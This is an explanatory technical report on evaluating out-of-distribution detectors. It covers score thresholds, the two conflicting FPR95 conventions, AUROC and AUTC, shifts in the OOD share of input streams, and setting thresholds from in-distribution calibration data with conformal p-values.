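# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors under shifting input mixtures

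## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and how its inputs can change

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that fall outside what its builders designed it for. Inputs within that scope are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because most models produce an output for any input. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, will put a picture into one of its classes even if the picture shows nothing on the list, and it may do so with high confidence. For each input, an OOD detector decides whether to let the model's answer stand or flag the input for other handling, such as review by a person.

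*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for detectors, gives the example of an animal image classifier that receives a picture of a car, which is OOD. A dog is ID, and so is a blurry dog, because the classifier should still label it correctly. For text, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) collects queries to a digital assistant that supports 150 kinds of request. A request to move 100 dollars from savings to checking is ID, but a question about how the user's sports teams are doing is OOD because no supported request covers it. If the detector flags that question, the assistant can say that it cannot help instead of giving an unrelated reply. The unsupported queries in this dataset read much like the supported ones, and the best system that Larson and colleagues tried caught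 only 66 percent of the unsupported queries.

An unusual input is not necessarily OOD. Anomaly detection looks for points that differ a lot from the rest, but as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out, such a point can come from a sparse region of the training data without any change in distribution. Zhang and colleagues offer a strict definition of OOD. One distribution is OOD relative to another if, for any fraction less than 1, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that fraction of the first distribution's probability and essentially none of the second's. In principle, some boundary therefore separates the two almost perfectly, but a detector does not have that boundary. It reduces each input to a single score, and the two groups' scores usually overlap.

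### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

The detector gives each input a number, called its score. In this report, a higher score means that the input is more likely OOD, and the detector flags any input whose score is above a threshold. Some papers reverse the scale. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), for example, flags an input when its score falls below the threshold. The logic is the same, but anyone comparing two papers has to check whether a higher score means more or less likely OOD in each.

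Scores can come from many places inside a model. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses a very simple one based on softmax, the function that usually turns a classifier's raw outputs into class probabilities. The score is the largest of these probabilities with its sign reversed, so it is higher when the classifier is less sure of its top class. The top probability is misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it averaged 91 percent. But a random digit image still got a higher top probability than a random noise image about 90 percent of the time. The score therefore ranks inputs well, but one can't simply set the threshold at "50 percent sure" and expect sensible results.

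The action a flag triggers depends on the system. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a setup for a commercial dialogue system in which a small classifier answers first, and any query with a score above the threshold goes to a larger, more expensive language model for the final decision. They tried thresholds of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and each lower threshold sends more queries to the larger model.

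An input is either ID or OOD, and the detector either flags it or lets it through, which makes four outcomes. A flagged OOD input is a detection and an unflagged one is a miss. A flagged ID input is a false alarm; an unflagged ID input is a correct acceptance. Several rates follow:

- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags.
- The **detection rate** is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the **miss rate** is the share that it lets through. The two add up to 1.
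- The **flag rate** is the share of all inputs that it flags, ID and OOD together.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD.

Each threshold gives the detector one false-alarm rate and one detection rate, and this pair is its **operating point**. Papers more often use the terms "true positive" and "false positive". Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers count ID inputs as "positive" and others count OOD inputs, so "false-positive rate" can mean the false-alarm rate in one paper and the miss rate in another.

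The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the detector's threshold varies across its full range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores above a randomly chosen ID input. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

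### A running example

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and another with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. Real scores are seldom distributed this neatly, but the example makes the arithmetic easy to check.

Put the threshold at 1.645. Five percent of a standard normal distribution lies above that value, so the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The threshold sits (3 − 1.645)/2 ≈ 0.68 standard deviations below the OOD mean, which leaves 75.1 percent of OOD scores above it. That is the detection rate, and the miss rate is 24.9 percent. For a batch of 1,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, the expected counts, rounded, are:

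| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 75 detections | 25 misses | 100 |
| ID inputs | 45 false alarms | 855 correct acceptances | 900 |
| All inputs | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is 12 percent and the precision is 75/120, or 62.5 percent. Someone running this detector sees only the bottom row. They would have to check the 120 flagged inputs to measure the precision, and find the 25 OOD inputs among the 880 unflagged ones, which they had no reason to check, to measure the miss rate.

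The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD score exceeds a random ID score. The OOD score minus the ID score is normal, with mean 3 and variance 1² + 2² = 5, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√5) ≈ 0.91, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That is good by the usual standards of the field, but the detector still misses a quarter of the OOD inputs at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the detection rate to 84.1 percent but also raises the false-alarm rate to 15.9 percent. The 6.7 percent of OOD inputs that score below 0, the ID average, are impractical to detect, because a threshold low enough to catch any of them would flag more than half of all ID inputs.

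Accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector gets right, is a poor guide here. The detector in the table gets 930 of 1,000 inputs right, but one that never flagged anything would get 900. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided accuracy because always guessing the more common class scores very well when that class is far more common than the other.

### A batch as a mixture

The 100 OOD inputs in that batch of 1,000 were an assumption, and in use the number varies. The standard way to write this down treats a batch as a mixture of two distributions:

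P_batch(x) = (1 − π) · P_ID(x) + π · P_OOD(x)

Here x is an input, P_ID is the distribution of familiar inputs, P_OOD is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and π, the **OOD share**, is a number between 0 and 1. Each input is drawn from P_OOD with probability π and from P_ID otherwise. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, took the formula from Peter Huber's 1964 statistical work on contaminated data. Krumpl and colleagues use it to describe the stream of inputs that a deployed model receives, and they treat π as unknown.

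With the mixture in hand, the flag rate and the precision become formulas:

flag rate = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × detection rate

precision = π × detection rate / flag rate

Both contain π, but the false-alarm rate and the detection rate do not, because each is computed from only one of the two distributions. The AUROC does not contain π either, because it always compares one input from each distribution.

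In published tests, π is often little more than a by-product of how many examples each dataset contains. Across the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, it ranged from 4.5 percent in a test on news stories to 80 percent in a test on digits. The test set of Larson and colleagues has 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 unsupported ones, so π is 18 percent. High values also occur outside the laboratory. Zaera and colleagues report about 68 percent in one public test set of queries to a live gaming chatbot.

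### What can change from one batch to the next

The formula has three ingredients, π, P_ID and P_OOD, and each can change while the others stay put.

A change in π alone is a **prevalence shift**. For example, the assistant gets the same kinds of supported and unsupported questions as before, but a larger share are unsupported. Such changes can be abrupt. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested streams with OOD shares from 1 to 50 percent, in which the OOD inputs arrived either scattered or in solid blocks. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) includes experiments with runs of one to three all-OOD batches, separated by ID batches. In such a stream, π can jump between 0 and 1 from batch to batch while its long-run average stays steady.

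P_ID changes when the **make-up** of the familiar part changes, meaning which kinds of ID input it contains and in what proportions. Typically, the cause is a new camera, which makes the same objects look different in the pictures. Researchers call this covariate shift and use semantic shift for the appearance of new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a driving model trained in sunny weather. The model should still recognize a car in the snow, which is a covariate shift, but should reject a deer, which is a semantic shift because deer are not among its classes. The paper describes the stream as a mixture of three parts, which can be reduced to two by counting cars in sun and cars in snow together as ID. If 60 percent of the pictures show cars in sun, 30 percent cars in snow and 10 percent deer, then π is 10 percent and the ID part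 is two-thirds sun and one-third snow.

That sum assumes that snow counts as ID, which not everyone would accept. Zhang and colleagues treat a familiar class under unfamiliar conditions as ID, so flagging it is an error. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of tests on medical images, think a detector should be able to distinguish such inputs from ordinary ID ones. Medical training data are scarce, so a model may well fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and a hospital would want to know. Both positions are reasonable, for different systems. The choice has to come before any measurement because it decides what counts as an error. If the builders of the driving model never meant it for snow, the same stream has an OOD share of 40 percent, and a flag on a snowy car is a correct detection instead of a false alarm.

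P_OOD changes when different kinds of unfamiliar input arrive. The usual division is between **near-OOD** inputs, which resemble ID inputs, and **far-OOD** inputs, which do not. *OODformer* (2021) gives a near-OOD example in which "truck" is a class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, while the pickup trucks in its sister collection CIFAR-100 are OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures of house numbers or bare textures are far-OOD. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD data differ from ID data only in their classes, whereas far-OOD data also differ in style or quality, which gives a detector more evidence.

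Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, but the size of the gap varies. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) reports an AUROC of 83.5 percent on near-OOD inputs and 91.2 percent on far-OOD inputs for a conventionally trained classifier that sorts photographs into 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.9 and 80.5 percent. The way the benchmark's makers, Zhang and colleagues, labeled datasets as near or far may partly explain the difference. They sorted datasets by what the pictures show for the CIFAR collections, but by how well existing detectors did for the larger photograph collections, so the sorting itself partly creates the gap there. The labels are a reasonable first guess about difficulty, but a detector still needs to be tested on each kind of input.

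In the running example, a prevalence shift changes how many inputs come from each bell curve but not the curves themselves. A new camera can move or widen the ID curve, which starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A shift from far-OOD to near-OOD inputs would typically lower the OOD curve's mean from 3, toward the ID scores. When either curve changes, the fixed threshold of 1.645 can produce a different false-alarm rate or detection rate, which is called **threshold drift**.

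### The same quantities in medical screening

Screening programs, which examine large numbers of mostly healthy people for one disease, make the same decision and use their own terms for its parts.

| OOD detection | Medical screening |
|---|---|
| ID input | person without the disease |
| OOD input | person with the disease |
| OOD share, π | prevalence |
| Flag | call-back for more tests |
| Flag rate | call-back rate (in the screening literature, recall rate) |
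| Detection rate | sensitivity |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − specificity |
| Precision | positive predictive value |
| Change in ID make-up | a new scanner, or a different age group attending |
| Change in OOD make-up | more small, early tumors among the cancers |

The match is close but not exact. A new scanner changes the images of both sick and healthy people, so it affects both parts of the mixture, although most of its effect on the call-back rate comes from healthy people when few people in the batch are sick. The threshold in screening is often a radiologist's readiness to call someone back, which isn't recorded as a number. Screening also looks for a disease that doctors have described in advance, whereas the OOD inputs that reach a deployed model can be anything. However, clinics learn more about their errors than users of a detector do, because an OOD input that the detector misses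 may leave no trace. In screening, further tests show whether most call-backs were warranted, and some missed cancers later cause symptoms, so a program's own records can show that its threshold has drifted.

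## What "false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate" holds fixed

Papers on OOD detection usually report the AUROC and the false-positive rate at one operating point, a 95 percent true-positive rate (FPR95). To compute FPR95, an evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the positive inputs, then measures the fraction of negative inputs that the detector misclassifies. Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive.

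If ID inputs are the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95 percent of them. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is a miss rate. If OOD inputs are the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector flags 95 percent of them. A false positive is then an ID input that the detector flags, so FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. Calling these two rates ID-positive FPR95 and OOD-positive FPR95 helps to keep them apart.

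In the running example, the ID-positive version uses a threshold of 1.645 and gives a false-positive rate of 24.9 percent. The OOD-positive version uses the threshold that 95 percent of OOD inputs score above. The OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so this threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at 3 − 1.645 × 2 = −0.29. This is below the mean ID score of 0, so most ID inputs score above it, and the false-positive rate is 61.4 percent.

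| | ID-positive FPR95 | OOD-positive FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | false-alarm rate, at 5% | detection rate, at 95% |
| Source of the threshold | ID data | OOD test data |
| Threshold in the example | 1.645 | −0.29 |
| Reported number | miss rate, 24.9% | false-alarm rate, 61.4% |
| Random guessing | 95% | 95% |

Both numbers come from the same ROC curve. They differ so much here because the OOD scores are more spread out than the ID scores, and the long tail of low OOD scores lowers the OOD-positive threshold. Suppose a second detector has the spreads reversed, with a standard deviation of 2 for ID scores and 1 for OOD scores. Its AUROC is the same 0.91, but its ID-positive FPR95 is 61.4 percent and its OOD-positive FPR95 is 24.9 percent. Which detector has the lower FPR95 therefore depends on which class is treated as positive.

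### How the field came to have two versions

Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose 2016 baseline much later work builds on, reported the AUROC and the AUPR instead of performance at a chosen threshold. The AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, and it depends on the OOD share. They computed the AUPR twice, once with each group as the positive class, whereas the AUROC is the same either way.

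A year later, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced the fixed point along with ODIN, a detector that rescales a classifier's softmax and slightly alters each picture to push ID and OOD scores apart. The paper treated ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. On one pairing of datasets, ODIN cut the false-positive rate at the fixed point from the baseline's 34.7 percent to 4.3 percent, while the AUROC rose only from 95.3 to 99.1 percent. When detectors are already good, a fixed point shows differences between them more clearly than the AUROC does.

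The ID-positive FPR95 can also show failures that the AUROC hides. When Liang and colleagues tested the baseline on a CIFAR-100 classifier with random noise as the OOD input, one network had a respectable-looking AUROC of 84.3 percent. But at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID images, it missed 99.2 percent of the noise, which is worse than guessing. The noise images probably all got nearly the same score, higher than about 84 percent of the ID scores but still below the threshold. If so, the OOD-positive FPR95 would have been roughly 16 percent, which would have looked fairly good.

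*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) makes OOD inputs the positive class. Its method trains a detector on a large set of OOD examples separate from those in the test. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average baseline FPR95 of 34.9 percent, almost the same as the 34.7 percent that Liang and colleagues had reported for a CIFAR-10 classifier. This match is not a replication, because the 34.9 percent is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD, while the 34.7 percent is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID. The networks and OOD datasets also differed.

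Both versions are still in use. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) treats ID inputs as positive, while OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) treats OOD inputs as positive, and so does *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for detectors that monitor an AI agent as it acts.

### A new threshold for every OOD dataset

An ID-positive threshold depends only on ID data and the score, so it doesn't change when the evaluator swaps one OOD dataset for another. Bitterwolf and colleagues' test set, NINCO, has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, none showing anything from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard photograph collection. For their best detector, the average miss rate across the 64 classes was 27.5 percent. It missed no sweet peas, but it missed 84 percent of the donuts, which it often confused with bagels, and about 98 percent of the Galápagos fur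 seals, which it often confused with sea lions. Because the threshold was the same for every class, these figures all describe one detector that someone could install and run.

When OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the OOD data. Suppose the detector in the running example also faces an easier OOD dataset, with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 2.71 flags 95 percent of this dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. A results table would then list 61.4 percent for the hard dataset and 0.3 percent for the easy one, but no single threshold produces both rates. At 2.71, the detector catches only 56 percent of the hard OOD inputs, and at −0.29 it raises false alarms on 61.4 percent of ID inputs regardless of which OOD dataset it faces.

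Real results tables have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues test each CIFAR-10 detector against six OOD datasets, so each detector has six thresholds. Mittag and colleagues compute the figure separately for each episode, a single run of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. With 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, each detector has 180 thresholds.

To find any of these thresholds, the evaluator has to know which test inputs are OOD, and nobody has those labels in deployment. The resulting "false-alarm rate" can also change when only the OOD inputs do. In one experiment, Mittag and colleagues exaggerated the spacecraft's movements to varying degrees and measured one detector's OOD-positive FPR95. As the severity of the fault rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate fell from 69.5 to 17.0 percent. It fell because the threshold rose along with the faulty flights' scores,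 not because fault-free flights became easier to recognize.

Their benchmark also includes alarm thresholds computed from fault-free flights, which could be used in deployment. Two detectors with nearly the same average OOD-positive FPR95, 37.8 and 38.4 percent, differed greatly in how long they took to raise an alarm with these thresholds. The first took 272 steps on average, out of a possible 334, and the second took 49. Part of that gap comes from the rules for setting the thresholds, since the slower detector's threshold was the highest score seen on held-out fault-free data, a very cautious choice.

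Hendrycks and colleagues use the OOD-positive version to compare strong detectors at one strict threshold, not to describe a deployed detector, and they point out that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms is valuable in practice. This use is fair, because a researcher who wants to know which of two scores does better at a high detection rate can read this off the ROC curve without asking where a threshold would come from. The metric is misused when someone reads the result as a forecast of false alarms, or treats its average over datasets as a property of the detector.

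Even as a comparison, though, the metric depends heavily on the 5 percent of OOD inputs that look most familiar, and some of those may actually be ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of several popular OOD datasets and found ID objects in 59.5 percent of the pictures from one dataset. If 10 percent of the OOD set in the running example is really ID, the ID-positive FPR95 rises from 24.9 to 31.9 percent, because the detector correctly accepts most of the mislabeled inputs and the evaluator counts them as misses. The OOD-positive FPR95 rises from 61.4 to 77 percent, because the threshold has to drop far enough to flag many of the mislabeled inputs.

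Even when ID inputs are the positives and set the threshold, the detector can change from one row of the table to the next. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out pictures from each OOD dataset to choose among 210 combinations of ODIN's two settings, and different settings give different scores. They found, however, that the choice of OOD pictures for tuning made little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune their settings to the test datasets, but their threshold depends on which test dataset is used.

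### The 2023 critique and the AUTC

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) pooled their five sets of real OOD images into one called "All Images" because a detector in the real world must use one threshold for all inputs. In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argued that the field paid too little attention to the threshold and called for a single threshold across all OOD datasets.

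They also objected to the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID score is between 0.50 and 0.51 and every OOD score is between 0.52 and 0.53, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a slight shift in the scores would ruin any fixed threshold. Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), rewards a wide gap. It takes scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds t, and then averages the two results:

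AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [false-alarm rate(t) + miss rate(t)] dt

Lower is better. The integral of the false-alarm rate is simply the mean ID score, and the integral of the miss rate is 1 minus the mean OOD score. The formula therefore reduces to

AUTC = ½ [1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)]

The AUTC depends only on the distance between the two average scores, as a fraction of the full score range. This makes it sensitive to rescaling, one of the weaknesses that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. If the scores in the running example range from −5 to 10, the distance of 3 is a fifth of the range and the AUTC is 0.40. Adding one outlier with a score of 25 doubles the range and worsens the AUTC to 0.45, while the AUROC barely changes. Taking logarithms or applying any other nonlinear transformation to the scores would also change the AUTC, so a difference in AUTC between two detectors partly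 reflects how their scores are scaled.

The AUTC also gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, and to every threshold, including ones that nobody would choose. It also conflicts with calibration. If a detector is calibrated, about 70 percent of the inputs it scores at 0.7 are OOD, so it has to give middling scores to ambiguous inputs, whereas the AUTC is best when every score is close to 0 or 1.

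The AUTC has some value as a warning about thin margins, but it doesn't indicate how many errors to expect. The critique's request for one threshold is more useful and doesn't require a new metric. An evaluator can meet that request by fixing the score's settings, setting one threshold and reporting the miss rate on every OOD dataset.

### Choosing which error to fix

A false-alarm target of 5 percent is conventional, which makes results easy to compare with older ones, but a particular system may need a different target depending on how harmful its errors are. The table applies three targets to the earlier batch of 1,000 inputs, 100 of which are OOD.

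| Target | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 2.33 | 37 | 9 |
| 5% false alarms | 1.645 | 25 | 45 |
| 95% detection | −0.29 | 5 | 553 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 percent avoids 12 misses but adds 36 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. Raising detection to 95 percent avoids another 20 misses but adds 508 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 25 times as harmful. These break-even points apply to this detector and this OOD share.

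A false-alarm target suits systems where familiar inputs vastly outnumber unfamiliar ones and each flag takes up someone's time. With a million ID inputs a day, 5 percent means 50,000 false alarms and 1 percent means 10,000, and a team of reviewers knows which of those it can handle. The builders can set such a target before they have seen any OOD inputs. However, the target doesn't limit the miss rate, as in the fur seal example. The threshold for a 1 percent target also depends on fewer extreme scores than the threshold for a 5 percent one, so setting it accurately takes more ID data.

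A detection target makes sense when a miss would do serious harm and the builders know what they need to detect, as in screening for a particular disease. They need a representative sample of it, because detecting 95 percent of one kind of OOD input does not guarantee the same for another. The exact target also strongly affects the false-alarm rate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 90 percent instead of 95 for text, and in the running example that change alone would cut the rate from 61.4 to 33 percent.

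A detector whose threshold is set to meet a detection target can still be deployed. Its builders compute the threshold once, on labeled OOD examples kept apart from the test data, then keep it fixed and report both error rates on every test set. For builders who have no OOD examples, DeVries and Taylor suggest using ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This is easy to do, but it assumes that unfamiliar inputs get scores similar to those of hard familiar ones, which the builders should check where they can.

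### Finding out which convention a paper or library used

A reader can usually settle the question in a few minutes:

1. **Find the sentence that defines the metric and look at what it counts.** "OOD inputs accepted" means ID-positive, and "ID inputs flagged" means OOD-positive. If the definition mentions only true and false positives, look at the neighboring ones. DeVries and Taylor, for example, don't name the positive class under FPR95 but do under AUROC.
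2. **Don't rely on citations or on an earlier version.** Mittag and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues for the metric but compute it the other way round. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the first version of OpenOOD as ID-positive, while the paper on version 1.5 describes OOD inputs as positive.
3. **In code, find the scores that determine the threshold.** A cutoff taken from the ID scores gives a miss rate, and one taken from the OOD scores gives a false-alarm rate. If the code calls a ready-made ROC function, check which group has the label 1 and whether a higher score counts as evidence for that group.
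4. **Run the code on made-up scores.** Draw 100,000 ID scores and 100,000 OOD scores from the two bell curves of the running example. A result near 25 percent means ID-positive, and one near 61 percent means OOD-positive. If the result is 99 percent or more, the library expects scores that run in the opposite direction, so reverse the sign and try again. The unequal spreads are essential, since two bell curves of equal width would give the same number under both conventions.
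5. **If there is no code, compare pooled results with separate ones.** Under the ID-positive convention, the FPR95 for a pooled OOD set is the average of the figures for its parts, weighted by size, as long as the detector's settings stay the same. Under the OOD-positive convention, it generally isn't. Pooling equal numbers from the hard and easy OOD datasets above gives an ID-positive FPR95 of 13.2 percent, exactly the average of 24.9 and 1.5. The OOD-positive figure is 34 percent, while the average of its parts is 31.

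## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data

Builders who choose a false-alarm target can set the threshold without any OOD inputs. They need a **calibration set**, a sample of ID inputs that played no part in building the model or the detector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish the model and the detector, including every setting that affects the score, and freeze them.
2. Score the n inputs in the calibration set and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
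3. Multiply the target false-alarm rate α by n + 1 and round down to a whole number k. The k-th highest score is the threshold.
4. Freeze the threshold, then measure the false-alarm rate on ID inputs from outside the calibration set.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5 percent target, k is 50, so the detector flags any new input that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. This kind of cutoff is called a quantile. In the running example, it would be near 1.645, and the builders could find it without knowing that the scores follow a bell curve.

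The score must be final before calibration begins. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) describe a detector that computes two statistics for each picture, converts each to a rank between 0 and 1, and takes the larger rank as its score. If the two statistics are independent, the larger rank exceeds 0.95 for 9.75 percent of ID pictures, so a cutoff of 0.95 would give nearly twice the intended false alarm rate of 5 percent. They therefore calibrate the combined score on separate data. A new version of the model also needs a new threshold, because it can change the scores.

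### Which data to calibrate on

Training data are the easiest to get but the worst choice for setting the threshold. In July 2026, Balachandran compared thresholds set on different data sources across 96 model-dataset combinations, covering images, text and documents. The score was an input's distance from its nearest neighbors among stored ID examples. With a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, thresholds set on training data gave false alarms on 19.4 percent of new ID inputs, compared with 10.0 percent for thresholds set on held-out test data. With training-data thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 1.3 to 2.2 times the target across all four model families.

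Balachandran traced the gap to the spread of the models' internal features. The detector rescales these features so that training inputs vary equally in every direction, but new ID inputs vary by a different amount. Correcting the features' average closed none of the gap, while correcting both average and spread closed about three-quarters of it. Balachandran calls this drift, which suggests that the data changed between training and testing. That is unlikely for the CIFAR images in the experiments, because the training and test images come from the same collection. The training inputs probably look unusually typical because the detector's measure of "typical" was fitted to them.

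A small difference in scores can cause a gap this large. Suppose new ID scores in the running example average 0.42 higher than training scores. Thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 10, 5 and 1 percent then give 19.4, 11 and 2.8 percent, so the error is proportionally larger for stricter targets.

Builders can set some data aside before training starts, although Balachandran describes training data as all that a real deployment has. Bomatter and colleagues reserved 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, calibrated on those, and found that the false-alarm rate on the test images closely followed the target. Their detector works differently from Balachandran's, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the result suggests that held-out training data can work well for calibration.

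Validation data, which builders use to choose between versions of a model or detector, are a less clear-cut choice for setting the threshold. A version chosen because it raised few false alarms on those data will probably raise more on other inputs. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) seems to show this effect. It set thresholds for phishing filters to flag 1 percent of legitimate emails, using either the validation set or 2,000 separate legitimate emails. With scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the validation threshold flagged 4.0 percent of legitimate test emails, while the threshold from the separate emails flagged 0.8 percent.

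Most of that difference comes from ties. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so many emails shared each score and a threshold had to flag all of them or none. For a smaller classifier with 1,176 distinct scores, the two thresholds gave nearly the same result, 0.8 and 0.6 percent. The rule in step 3 handles ties cautiously by flagging only scores strictly above the threshold, but this can lower the detection rate. With GPT-4o, which gave 10 distinct scores, the cautious threshold flagged 0.1 percent of legitimate emails, but the detection rate fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent. Builders should therefore count the distinct scores before they trust a threshold.

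Test data work well for calibration if the builders split them, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-alarm rate. The usual calculation of ID-positive FPR95 sets the threshold on all the ID test inputs, so the false-alarm rate on those inputs is 5 percent by construction. This works for comparing miss rates, but it provides no evidence that the detector will flag 5 percent of other ID inputs.

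The threshold also depends on how the builders collected the ID inputs. Bista and colleagues point out that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample, partly because the system cleared some of them automatically. Suppose the builders in the running example recalibrate using only ID inputs that scored below the old threshold of 1.645. The highest-scoring 5 percent are missing, so the threshold drops to 1.30 and the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75 percent.

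### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen calibration set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied how the error rate depends on the particular sample.

Replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that score above it. If there are no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The threshold is the k-th highest score, so its false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

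false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is m = k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). For a 5 percent target, this gives:

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 200 inputs, the uncertainty is large enough to change how the detector behaves. In the running example, the miss rate is 21 percent when the false-alarm rate is 8.4 percent, and 30 percent when the false-alarm rate is 2.4 percent. Two teams could install the same detector with the same target and get results this far apart by chance. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many inputs.

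Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on about 530,000 extra images from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and measured the actual rate on the roughly 520,000 remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10 percent, and the Beta distribution that fitted them best was very close to the predicted one, whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. Every image came from the same collection, so the experiment confirms the size of the sampling error under ideal conditions but does not test the threshold on photographs from elsewhere.

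The final measurement in step 4 also has sampling error. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to approximations of computer simulations, describes the measured rate as a binomial variable whose underlying probability follows the Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, the standard deviation of the measured false-alarm rate is about 1 percentage point, up from 0.7 with calibration error alone. A measured rate of 6 percent is therefore unsurprising when the target is 5 percent.

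### Conformal p-values and the extra 1

The rule in step 3 comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranks of scores to control error rates. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to detecting outliers. Each new input gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, which is the same as flagging scores above the k-th highest calibration score. If 12 of 1,000 calibration scores are at or above the new score, p is 13/1,001, or 1.3 percent, and a detector with a 5 percent target flags the input. The p-value measures how rare such a high score is among ID inputs. The chance that the input is OOD also depends on the share of inputs that are OOD and how they score, so a p-value of 1.3 percent does not mean that the input has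 a 98.7 percent chance of being OOD.

The extra 1 counts the new input. If that input is ID, it is one of n + 1 similar inputs and is equally likely to have any rank among them. Leaving out the 1 makes the detector flag too many ID inputs, especially with small calibration sets. With 20 calibration inputs and a 5 percent target, the uncorrected rule flags a new input if at most one calibration score is at or above its own. This puts the new input in the top two of 21, which happens for 9.5 percent of ID inputs on average. The corrected rule flags it only if its score is higher than all 20 calibration scores, which happens for 4.8 percent. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correction changes the average by 0.1 percentage points.

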